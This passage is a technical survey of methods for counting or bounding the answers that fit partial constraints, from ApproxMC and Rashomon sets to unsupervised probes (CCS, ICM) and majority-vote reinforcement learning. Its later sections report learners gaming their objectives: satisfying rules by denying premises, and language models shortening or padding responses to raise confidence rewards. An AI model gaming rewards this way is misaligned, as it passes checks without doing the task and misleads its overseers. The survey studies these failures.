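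Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that random divisions of this kind make approximate counting possible for a program that can tell whether a formula has a solution. In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random parity constraints to reduce a set of solutions to a single one. The method became practical much later, once solvers had improved, and in 2013 Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi released a counter called ApproxMC. Its recent versions work as follows:

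1. A solver lists solutions up to a limit. If it runs out before reaching the limit, the count is exact.
2. Otherwise the program adds random parity constraints until the number of surviving solutions is below the limit.
3. It doubles the number of survivors once for every constraint added. If 40 solutions survive 12 constraints, the estimate is 40 × 4,096 = 163,840.
4. It repeats the process with new random constraints and takes the median of the estimates.

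The guarantee comes from the lack of any link between one string's result and another's. If 100 solutions should survive on average, the standard deviation of the number that do is at most 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, the number is off by more than 30 at most one time in nine. The median of nine independent runs is off by that much only if at least five of them are, which happens less than 0.15% of the time. (ApproxMC's own proof is longer, because the program decides how many constraints to add as it goes.)

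Users choose the tolerance and the confidence. With the standard settings that Shaw and Meel report, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, in either direction, at least 80% of the time. Other approximate methods can be faster but give weaker guarantees. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) notes that these guarantees limit the error in at most one direction.

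*Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang, 2025) describes ApproxMC7, which trades precision for speed. It checks only whether any solution remains as parity constraints are added, and looks for the largest number of constraints that still leaves one. If that number is m, the total number of solutions is probably near 2ᵐ. In one example with about 13,000 variables and an allowed error of a factor of 14, ApproxMC7 made 17 calls to the solver, compared with 336 for ApproxMC.

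The method works only when the allowed error is more than a factor of two, so it can't separate one answer from two. For tighter estimates, *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (Lei, Takisaka and colleagues, 2025) still starts from ApproxMC6 and makes it 1.65 to 2.46 times faster by choosing better internal settings. At the standard tolerance, ApproxMC6 lists about 70 solutions before it starts estimating, so it counts smaller sets exactly.

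The estimate from a single run can be far off. If every solution has an even number of 1s in the first three positions, a parity constraint on exactly those positions keeps all the solutions or none. Taking the median of repeated runs makes such errors unlikely to affect the result. Constraints that involve fewer positions are easier for the solver, but *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) notes that they give a weaker guarantee. One use it lists is counting the keys to a locked circuit that fit everything an observer has seen the circuit do, which directly measures how much freedom remains in the choice of key.

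These methods require constraints written as formulas that a solver can process. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) extends approximate counting to problems that mix discrete and continuous variables. But a reader's sense that an explanation is plausible can't be written as a formula, so no solver can count the plausible explanations.

### Sampling and repeated answers

If someone can draw answers at random from the feasible set, each equally likely, repeats give an estimate of the set's size, N. Any two draws match with probability 1/N, so the first match should come after roughly N pairs of draws. If the first repeat comes on draw T, there have been T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) gives this number as the natural estimate of N. A first repeat on the 100th draw gives an estimate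 of 4,950.

The number of draws needed to see a repeat grows with the square root of N, and for Sudoku grids it is about 100 billion. An estimate from one repeat is also very noisy. About one time in ten, the repeat comes so early that the estimate is less than a tenth of the true size. Waiting for more repeats reduces this noise, but it doesn't help if some answers turn up more often than others.

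The search for 17-clue Sudokus shows how large that error can be. The mathematician Gordon Royle had collected about 33,000 of these puzzles when a correspondent sent in 700, of which only 33 were new. McGuire and colleagues report an estimate of about 34,550 such puzzles in all, which assumes that both collections were random samples. Royle's list later reached 49,151. The estimate was probably too low because both searches tended to find the same puzzles.

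When some answers are more likely than others, the expected match rate is always higher, so the estimated number of answers is too low. The match rate estimates the *effective number* of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. This equals the true number only when every answer is equally likely.

Drawing answers so that each is equally likely is hard even for programs built to do it. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) ran several statistical tests on seven such programs, and only UniGen3 passed. UniGen3 uses the same kind of random division as ApproxMC. Guaranteeing nearly uniform samples also takes longer. Shaw and Meel's tool took 283.7 seconds on average to produce 500 samples with this guarantee, but 6.6 seconds with a sampler that aims for uniformity without guaranteeing it.

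Language models' answers are much further from uniform. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave four open-weight models logic puzzles with known sets of solutions. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most frequent solution made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers. If all six had been equally likely, that share would have been 26% for the number of draws used. If one solution takes 65% and the other five take 7% each, two draws match about 45% of the time. An estimate based on repeats would then give 2.2 solutions instead of six.

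The models could produce the other solutions. When added clues left only one solution, they found it 95% to 100% of the time on average, even if they rarely gave it without those clues. The solution they usually chose depended partly on how the problem was presented. They often behaved as if they filled in the item with the fewest options first and tried its values in the order stated. Randomising the presentation spread the answers more widely, and most models gave only slightly fewer valid answers.

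Training can concentrate a model's answers further. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that every correct answer earns the same reward, but the model learns only from the answers it generates. A correct answer that starts out slightly more common is therefore reinforced more often, which makes it more common still. One small model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 afterwards.

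Drawing more samples from a model helps surprisingly little in estimating how many answers remain. On Python tasks that had several hundred valid outputs on average, about 500 draws from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced only one to four different ones. Treating these as random draws from the feasible set would suggest that the tasks were almost fully determined. The repeated draws instead measure the model's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner settle on one passing answer when the constraints allow several.

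Asking several models helps only partly. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that two models together cover more answers than either alone. But any two of Hou and Tang's three main models favoured the same answer on 63% to 81% of the artificial puzzles, compared with about 30% if one had chosen at random. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that no other answer exists.

### Bounds on one quantity

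Often it is enough to know the range of values that some quantity takes across the remaining answers, without counting them. The economist Charles Manski has developed this idea since around 1990 under the name *partial identification*. The method is to find the lowest and highest values of the quantity that are consistent with the data and the stated assumptions.

In a survey of 1,000 people, 700 reply, and 420 of those have a job. If none of the 300 others has a job, the employment rate is 42%, and if all of them do, it is 72%. Every rate in between, in steps of one person, is also possible. A larger survey with the same response rate would give an equally wide range, because the uncertainty comes from missing answers, not sample size. If we assume that people who didn't reply are no more likely to have a job than those who did, the top of the range falls to 60%, but this narrower range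 is reliable only if the assumption is.

The same reasoning applies to the effects of a treatment. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, 80% of them recover, and 50% of the others recover. If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be between 40% and 90%, because nobody knows how it would have worked for the half who didn't take it. If nobody took it, the rate would be between 25% and 75%. The drug's average effect is therefore between −35 and +65 percentage points, so we can't tell from these data alone whether it helps or harms. If a coin toss had decided who took the drug, the two groups would be comparable and the estimate would be +30 points.

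With more complicated constraints, a computer can search for the smallest and largest possible values of a quantity without listing or counting the feasible set. If the constraints and the quantity are both linear, standard optimisation methods do this efficiently. Otherwise the search may miss the true extremes, which would make the reported range too narrow. When someone knows the probabilities of some events, the laws of probability give similar ranges for the probabilities of others.

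Separate intervals for two quantities can also hide a link between them. In Shaw and Meel's example, c and d can each take any value from 0 to 63, but only 64 of the 4,096 combinations satisfy the condition on the sum. Someone who needs both values has to find the possible pairs, which the two ranges alone don't show.

### The number of labels still needed

Another measure of the remaining freedom is the number of labels needed to settle on a good answer. Balcan and Blum, in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, work this out for learners that sort examples into two classes. They call a candidate *compatible* if it fits some expected relationship with the unlabelled data. For instance, the words on a web page and the words in links pointing to it should usually lead to the same classification. Checking whether a candidate meets this expectation takes many pages but no labels.

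If N candidates are compatible or nearly so, the number of randomly chosen labelled examples that is enough is

m = (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the error rate that the user will accept and δ is the accepted risk that the method fails. For an error rate of 10% and a confidence of 95%, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. A million candidates then call for about 175 labels. If compatibility cuts the candidates to eight, about 58 labels are enough.

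A candidate that is wrong on more than 10% of examples matches the labels of 58 random examples with probability below 0.9⁵⁸, or about 0.2%. With eight candidates, the chance that any bad one matches all 58 is below 2%. The rest of the 5% risk mostly covers the chance that the unlabelled examples fail to expose an incompatible candidate. A similar calculation shows that about 175 unlabelled examples are enough for that step.

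Because the formula contains the logarithm of N, halving the number of candidates lowers the number of labels needed by only about seven, and cutting a million candidates to eight lowers it by about 117. The formula gives a number of labels that is always enough, but fewer may do, especially if someone can choose which examples to label.

The guarantee applies only if the right answer is among the candidates and fully compatible. Otherwise, the constraint is too strict, and the unlabelled data can steer the learner away from the right answer. Balcan and Blum extend the formula to cases where the right answer is only partly compatible, but this leaves more candidates. They also describe a fallback that alternates between the compatibility ranking and the ranking the learner would have used without it. This does almost as well as the better of the two.

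### Models that fit almost equally well

With real data, the constraint is often only that a model should predict about as well as the best one available. The models that meet it form a *Rashomon set*. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Defining the set requires choosing a type of model, a reference model and a tolerance, such as an error rate within one percentage point of the reference model's. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the tolerance as a choice that depends on the application.

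*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that listing every model in the set is usually impossible. Researchers therefore train many models with different random choices and keep those that meet the tolerance, or search for a model with a particular property. One such search limits the search for a second passing answer to a single case, by looking for an equally accurate model that gives a certain person a different prediction.

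Similar accuracy only loosely limits how much models disagree. If ten models are each wrong on a different tenth of the cases, all of them are 90% accurate and any two disagree on 20% of cases. But all ten never agree on any case, so the *ambiguity*, which is the share of cases with some conflict, is 100%.

In experiments, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy. The size of this set of models and the amount of disagreement within it depended on different aspects of training, so a larger set didn't reliably mean more disagreement. Raising the tolerance beyond a moderate level admitted more models but added little disagreement.

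*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small sets of models gave nearly the same ambiguity as a set of roughly 2 million. The models in the small sets had to differ in every way that matters, including training data and settings. Fifty models that differ only in their random starting point could miss most of the disagreement.

Conflicts found this way are real, but finding none may only mean that the search was too narrow. Even complete agreement wouldn't show that a prediction is right, since all the models may reflect the same fault in the data. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes corrections that reduce conflict between models, some of which sacrifice accuracy. After such a correction, agreement is a poor guide to how far the data alone determined the predictions.

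### Count, spread and loss

A huge feasible set can be harmless. In all 6.67 × 10²¹ Sudoku grids, every row adds up to 45, so someone who wants only the sum of a row needs no clues. But two remaining answers can be enough for a disaster, for example when surviving records don't fully settle the load limits of two old bridges.

| Limits that fit the records | Number of answers | Spread | Worst result of sending a 10-tonne lorry across |
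|---|---|---|---|
| every whole number from 20 to 40 tonnes | 21 | 20 tonnes | safe crossing |
| 8 or 12 tonnes | 2 | 4 tonnes | overloaded bridge |

The second bridge has fewer possible weight limits, and they are closer together, but only the first bridge is safe for this lorry. A 30-tonne lorry cannot cross the second bridge, because both possible limits are below 30 tonnes, but the records don't show whether it can cross the first.

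The loss also depends on the driver's alternatives. If a detour takes an extra hour, uncertainty about the second bridge can lose the driver at most that hour. A cautious driver compares the worst outcome of each option across all the limits that fit the constraints and chooses the least bad. This comparison also shows which labels are worth obtaining. Learning that the first bridge holds 26 tonnes rather than 25 would change nothing for the 10-tonne lorry, but learning which of the two limits applies to the second bridge could save an hour.

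Even when many answers remain, they can fall into a few clusters of similar answers. Balcan and Blum describe a network of points in two equal groups, with every pair linked inside a group and relatively few links between the groups. Each point must be marked positive or negative, and a marking is compatible if few links join points with different marks. A great many markings are compatible, because changing a few marks in a compatible marking usually gives another. But each nearly matches one of four patterns: all positive, all negative, the correct division, or the correct division with its signs reversed.

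A handful of labels is enough to choose among the four patterns. Until those labels arrive, a chosen pattern could be wrong on every point, because the four include both the correct division and its reverse. The logarithm of the count would greatly overstate the number of labels needed, and the ease of choosing would not indicate how large the error from a wrong choice could be.

A count also doesn't give the probability of an error. If eight answers satisfy the constraints, the chance of getting the right one is one in eight only if each is equally likely to be chosen. The walking-person experiment in the first section showed that learners don't choose evenly. A learner with a helpful bias could find the right answer every time. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing how the answer was chosen as well as which other answers would have passed.

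For answers that vary continuously, such as physical constants, usually either one answer or infinitely many satisfy the constraints. Scientists often count free parameters instead, but one free parameter can matter more than ten others if the prediction of interest is very sensitive to it.

### When nobody can list the possible answers

The exact and approximate counters start from a description of every possible answer, which many questions lack. For example, investigators of an outbreak might consider contaminated water, contaminated food and contact between people, and find evidence against the last two. That leaves contaminated water, but this explanation is guaranteed to be correct only if the list included the true cause.

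Ecologists face a version of this problem when they estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones. To estimate the chance that the next observation is a new species, ecologists can divide the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised this rule during wartime codebreaking. If 500 observations include 40 species seen once, the chance is about 8%.

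This estimate requires independent observations from an unchanging source, but no assumption about how many species there are or how common each one is. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a bound of about 4.5 percentage points on its typical error for 500 observations. But the 8% could belong to a few uncommon species or to thousands of very rare ones, so this figure doesn't determine how many species remain. Forecasts of what a much larger sample would contain are unstable without further assumptions.

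*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the rule to the number of different meanings in a language model's answers. Counting the meanings in a small sample underestimates the total, so the method divides that count by the estimated share of future answers whose meaning has already appeared. If ten answers contain five meanings and three of these appear only once, the estimated share is 1 − 3/10, or 70%, and the estimated total is 5 ÷ 0.7, or about seven meanings. The formula fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because the estimated share is then zero, so the paper combines it with a second estimator.

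Even a good estimate describes only what the model would output if sampled again. If a model produces the same two answers many times each in 500 draws, no answer appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new one is zero. That may be nearly right for the model's next output even if hundreds of other valid answers exist. Software testers similarly can't list every wrong program, so they often make small changes to a correct program and check which altered versions pass the tests.

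A search over an incomplete list of possible answers gives a minimum for the number that remain, because extending the list can raise the count of different passing answers but never lower it. This minimum holds however the answers were found. Only a description that covers every possible answer can give a maximum.

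## Controlled experiments: models trained on constraints without labels

When constraints are partial, a learner's inductive bias determines which of the answers that satisfy them it reaches. That bias can come from the network's design, its initial weights or earlier training data. Researchers train models on constraints alone, then score them against labels to measure how often they reach the intended answer.

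### Physical rules and trivial outputs

Stewart and Ermon showed in 2016 that a network can learn from video using constraints instead of labels. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate the height of a thrown object in each frame. The only guidance was that the heights should follow a curve with the acceleration due to gravity. A network that outputs the same height for every frame violates this constraint, because constant heights imply zero acceleration.

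The constant-speed rule for a walking person allows the trivial answer of a constant position, so Stewart and Ermon added terms to the training score that rewarded variation in the reported positions and kept them within a fixed range. These terms exclude the trivial answer, but the constraints are still partial. If positions run from 0 to 10, replacing every position x with 10 − x also satisfies all the terms, so a network that confuses left with right can pass.

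### Satisfying "if P then Q" by denying P

A rule of the form "if P then Q" is satisfied whenever P is false, so a model can satisfy it by always denying P. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested how often training ends this way. They removed every label for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down reads as a 9, the original is a 6. A network could use the rule to learn what a 6 looks like, or satisfy it by no longer classifying upside-down images as 9s.

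A small calculation shows why the second outcome is likely. Let p be the probability that the network reads the upside-down image as a 9, and q the probability that it reads the original as a 6. If the two readings are independent, the network breaks the rule with probability p(1 − q). At the start, q is close to zero because no image is labeled 6. A small increase in q then lowers this probability by only p times that amount, while an equal decrease in p lowers it by almost the full amount. Training is therefore likely to lower p, and as p falls, learning to recognize the 6 does even less to reduce violations.

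The table gives average results over ten runs for a network trained without the rule and for seven methods of combining networks with rules.

| Method | Upside-down 6s read as 9 | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Variational learning | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Semantic Loss | 0.0% | 0.0% |
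| DeepStochLog | 65.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 22.3% | 92.3% |

Without the rule, the network read two-thirds of the upside-down 6s as 9s. Five of the seven methods almost eliminated this mistake, but four of those five never recognised a 6. The other two methods learned to recognise the 6s from the same rule, so the difference came from the learning method. On a second collection of handwritten digits, these two methods' success rates fell to 57% and 42%.

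Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success to truth values that are nearly always definite, which makes it harder to satisfy a rule only partly. That can't be the whole explanation, because "not a 9" is a definite value that satisfies the rule completely, and their network classified 78% of the upside-down 6s as "not a 9".

### Complete rules that training fails to satisfy

The same paper returns to the earlier puzzle of five digits and four sums, whose two shortcuts get only 0 and 1 right. Since 0s and 1s make up about 41% of the test images, a network that learns a shortcut should have about that accuracy, and two of the methods scored 41.1%.

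Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 makes the rules complete, because it determines the 2, and the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 then determine the 3 and the 4. With this sum added, one version of NeurASP rose to 97.4% and the matrix method rose to 68.3%. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1%, the score a network would get by labeling every image a 0, and DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2%.

These low scores seem more likely to come from a failure of training than from shortcuts that the methods couldn't escape, which is how Takemura and Inoue describe them, because a network that reads 0s and 1s wrongly breaks the rules 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1. Complete constraints guarantee a correct answer only if the learner satisfies them, and adding more rules doesn't help a learner that cannot satisfy the existing ones.

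### Contrast-consistent search

A language model can output a common misconception even when its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain the information needed for the right answer. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) to extract such information without labels. CCS assumes that if a model represents how likely statements are to be true, those values should obey the laws of probability.

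CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and turns each into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both, and CCS records the activations. It then adjusts them so that the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No" disappears. A *probe*, which is a small classifier, converts each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe gives p₊ to the "Yes" text and p₋ to the "No" text, the loss for that question is

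[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, the pair 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the total loss over all questions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also minimize this loss. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, the probe can output (1, 0) when the feature is present and (0, 1) when it is absent. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. With 20 questions, all 2²⁰ ways of answering them, about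 a million, reach this minimum.

A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. Replacing both outputs for a question with 1 minus their value reverses the answer. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first term of the loss is 0.01 for both pairs, but the original second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it measures only how close the smaller output is to 0. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the second term with one that treats outputs near 0 and 1 alike, so the reversal leaves the total loss unchanged. Since each answer can be reversed separately, one can turn any probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same corrected loss.

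The constraints also hold if every answer is reversed, so even with a successful probe, we can't tell from the constraints which of its two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the interpretation with accuracy above 50%, which requires some labeled answers.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

The theorems show that wrong optima exist, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that training might never reach them and that the probe may be unable to represent some of them. CCS uses a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. Such a probe can usually produce every possible pattern of answers when there are fewer texts than weights, but only a small share of them when the texts greatly outnumber the weights.

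To see what training finds in practice, the researchers used three language models: T5 with 11 billion parameters, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, and Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters. The data were film reviews, questions about short passages, and texts to be sorted by topic. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each setting. They also tried two standard methods that group activations by their largest differences, without a consistency rule.

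In the first experiment, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla and film reviews, all the unsupervised methods were good at telling positive from negative reviews until the words were added, when their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The two grouping methods separated the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS runs differed only in the probe's starting weights, but a substantial number also separated the reviews by the added word, with 100% accuracy, and others did not.

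The second experiment inserted a fictional expert's opinion, chosen at random from "Alice thinks it is positive" and "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes for Chinchilla then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. A probe trained with labels still predicted sentiment well, so the activations contained that information.

The probes may not have detected an opinion. Each text contained Alice's opinion, "positive" or "negative", followed by the proposed answer, also "positive" or "negative". As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe that only checked whether the two words matched would give the same results.

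A third experiment avoided this problem by describing Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. Almost half the CCS probes for Chinchilla matched her answers on company texts but were accurate on other topics. The two grouping methods mostly gave the correct topic.

The effects varied between models. The random words affected the instruction-tuned T5 less, and Alice's view had a clear effect on it only when stated five times. The model also remained accurate in the anti-capitalist experiment. On the topic data, the grouping methods found the correct answer for Chinchilla despite the random words.

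CCS also agreed with one of the grouping methods more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, so the consistency rule may have contributed little even when CCS succeeded. The most prominent feature in the activations seems to determine the result, and which feature that is depends on the model and the prompt.

Burns suggested that only a few features would look like truth, so someone could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each group's beliefs can be consistent, so adding more consistency rules wouldn't necessarily exclude them.

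### Internal Coherence Maximization

If consistency alone doesn't select the right answers, the tie-breaker has to be good. Wen and colleagues made it an explicit part of their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM). It searches for a set of labels with a high value of

α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies,

where α sets the balance between the two terms. *Mutual predictability* measures how well a pretrained language model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. It is the sum of the logarithms of those predicted probabilities. The consistency rules are simple. For instance, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than B, then B can't be better than A.

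One of the paper's examples has four statements to mark true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to mark the four statements. The consistency rule requires opposite marks within each pair, which leaves four. Mutual predictability favours giving statements 2 and 4 the same mark, because both put the more honest option first, and that leaves two. These two are exact opposites and the consistency rule accepts both, so the choice between them comes from the model's existing association of "harmless" with honesty.

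The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the label the model gives the highest probability, given the other labels, and repairs any inconsistency. It keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor set of labels, but it does this less often as the search continues.

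The table compares models that learned from ICM's labels with models that learned from supplied ones. For CCS, it shows the accuracy of the best probe.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers that may repeat misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

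The supplied labels for the first two tasks were the benchmarks' correct answers. For Alpaca they were single human judgements, which are less reliable than the majority of four judgements used for scoring.

Wen and colleagues then removed the consistency rules. Results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. The rules therefore mainly excluded trivial answers, while mutual predictability selected among the others. Starting from entirely wrong labels also reduced accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, because the search could correct those labels.

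The tie-breaker fails when the intended concept isn't one the model already favours. In a test designed to show this, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions were only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on mentioning the sun would have been consistent and, once the pattern was clear, easy to predict, but nothing directed the search towards that pattern.

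In a larger test, the researchers used ICM to train a reward model on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. A reward model scores responses during reinforcement learning. They then trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with this reward model and one with a reward model trained on human labels. A separate reward model, used in Anthropic's production systems, gave the two assistants about the same average score. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

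### A theory of coherence

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for results like these. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a prior model, normally a pretrained language model, gives to the whole set. The model could describe a highly coherent set in few bits, because each answer makes the others easier to predict. ICM maximises a closely related quantity, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others. For coherence, the model predicts each answer only from those earlier in a sequence.

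This kind of coherence is much more specific than agreement with a few rules, because it gives every set of answers a score, and one set usually scores highest. Whether that set is correct depends on the model that supplies the probabilities.

Their example about sauces shows that the most coherent answers may not be the most accurate, even when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split equally among the four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. The most coherent guess about a person is mayonnaise on both, which has a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for each other combination. But 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, compared with 30% for mayonnaise on each, so guessing mustard and ketchup would get more individual answers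 right on average.

The paper's guarantee combines coherence with N labelled examples. It considers a learner that balances accuracy on those labels against the coherence of its answers to all the questions. If the correct answers to the full set take b bits to describe under the prior model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's accuracy is at least

1 − √[(4b + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

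With 10,000 labels and a 5% risk of failure, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the correct answers take 100 bits to describe, and 37% if they take 1,000 bits. A better prior model describes the correct answers in fewer bits, so Qiu and colleagues recommend using the one closest to the process that generated the data. They argue that for language tasks this is usually a pretrained model.

The guarantee doesn't cover the case where there are no labels. For this case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining has already supplied the supervision, so maximising coherence alone can have much the same effect as using labels. They also caution that the theorem concerns a worst-case lower bound and doesn't establish that coherence works better than other methods in practice.

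Their own experiments are small. A Llama model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, using its answers to other problems as examples. Across 100 runs with different problems, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. If each run had stopped at its best round, the average would have been 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. Earlier versions of the procedure sometimes collapsed into coherent but poor answers, so the researchers mixed in samples that didn't depend on the revised examples.

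One objection is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model gives most such theories low probability because it has seen a great deal of evidence against them. They leave open whether this is enough to determine a unique answer. Their reply is also weaker for errors that are common in the training data, such as popular misconceptions, because a model can predict them easily.

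### Rewards from a model's own votes

Reinforcement learning can also reward agreement. In the most common design, a model answers the same problem several times, and the answers that match the most frequent one are rewarded. The model gets the highest reward when all its answers agree, whether or not the shared answer is correct. Other designs reward high confidence, but a model can also be confident in a wrong answer.

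He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show mathematically how voting amplifies the model's initial preference. If a share p of the model's answers agree with the majority, fully optimising the reward multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. With β equal to 1, a leading answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds of full optimisation. Actual training moves only part of the way each time, but if the same answer stays in the lead, it eventually makes up nearly all of the model's answers.

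The researchers tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on majority votes improved results on three sets of competition problems as much as training on correct answers did. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the settings postponed the decline, but even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

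Rewards based on confidence led to other trivial solutions. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a response, so shorter responses scored better, and the model's answers became too brief. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the response, and the model learned to add repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

Training on one problem at a time made the amplification easier to see. In 25 such experiments with a confidence reward, the model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the other 22 cases, training strengthened the initial preference, whether right or wrong.

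With the same number of training steps, the model remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but not on 512 or more. He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on them made the model more certain of its wrong answers but improved its results on two sets of competition problems.

That improvement means a model can get better at a benchmark even when almost every reward it receives is for a wrong answer, so the other successes don't show that the models' votes identified correct answers. Training may have helped in some other way, such as by making responses more consistent.

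### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how wrong votes can still help. Each training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to parameters they all share. In the cases the researchers measured, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem, and its wider effect depends on whether other wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

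The sum of 100 errors of equal size is about 10 times the size of one error if they point in unrelated directions, and 100 times if they all point the same way. Correct votes tend to share a direction, so in a large enough batch they outweigh unrelated errors, even when many votes are wrong.

The researchers compared the updates from majority votes and from correct answers for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 when the directions are identical. Their baseline was the cosine between two correct-answer updates from different problems, since these also differ. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the baseline was 0.606, and the cosine between a majority-vote update and a correct-answer update was 0.600. After correcting for the limited number of problems, the researchers estimated cosines between 0.997 and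 1.013 for majority-vote and correct-answer updates, which equal 1 within the margin of error.

The same model's first batch contained 76 problems where the majority was wrong. The researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these.

Another test changed correct labels on purpose. Reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length ruined it. The number of errors alone is therefore a poor measure of their harm.

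These measurements describe single updates, and small differences can accumulate over a full training run. Training on correct answers still gave better final results in the researchers' own comparison. Wilson and colleagues also expect majority votes to fail when errors have a common source, such as a widespread misconception.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why collapse requires many problems. Each problem has two possible answers and its own adjustable parameter, and a shared parameter shifts the answers to all the problems in the same direction. The shared parameter could represent a language model's preference for short answers or for a particular number.

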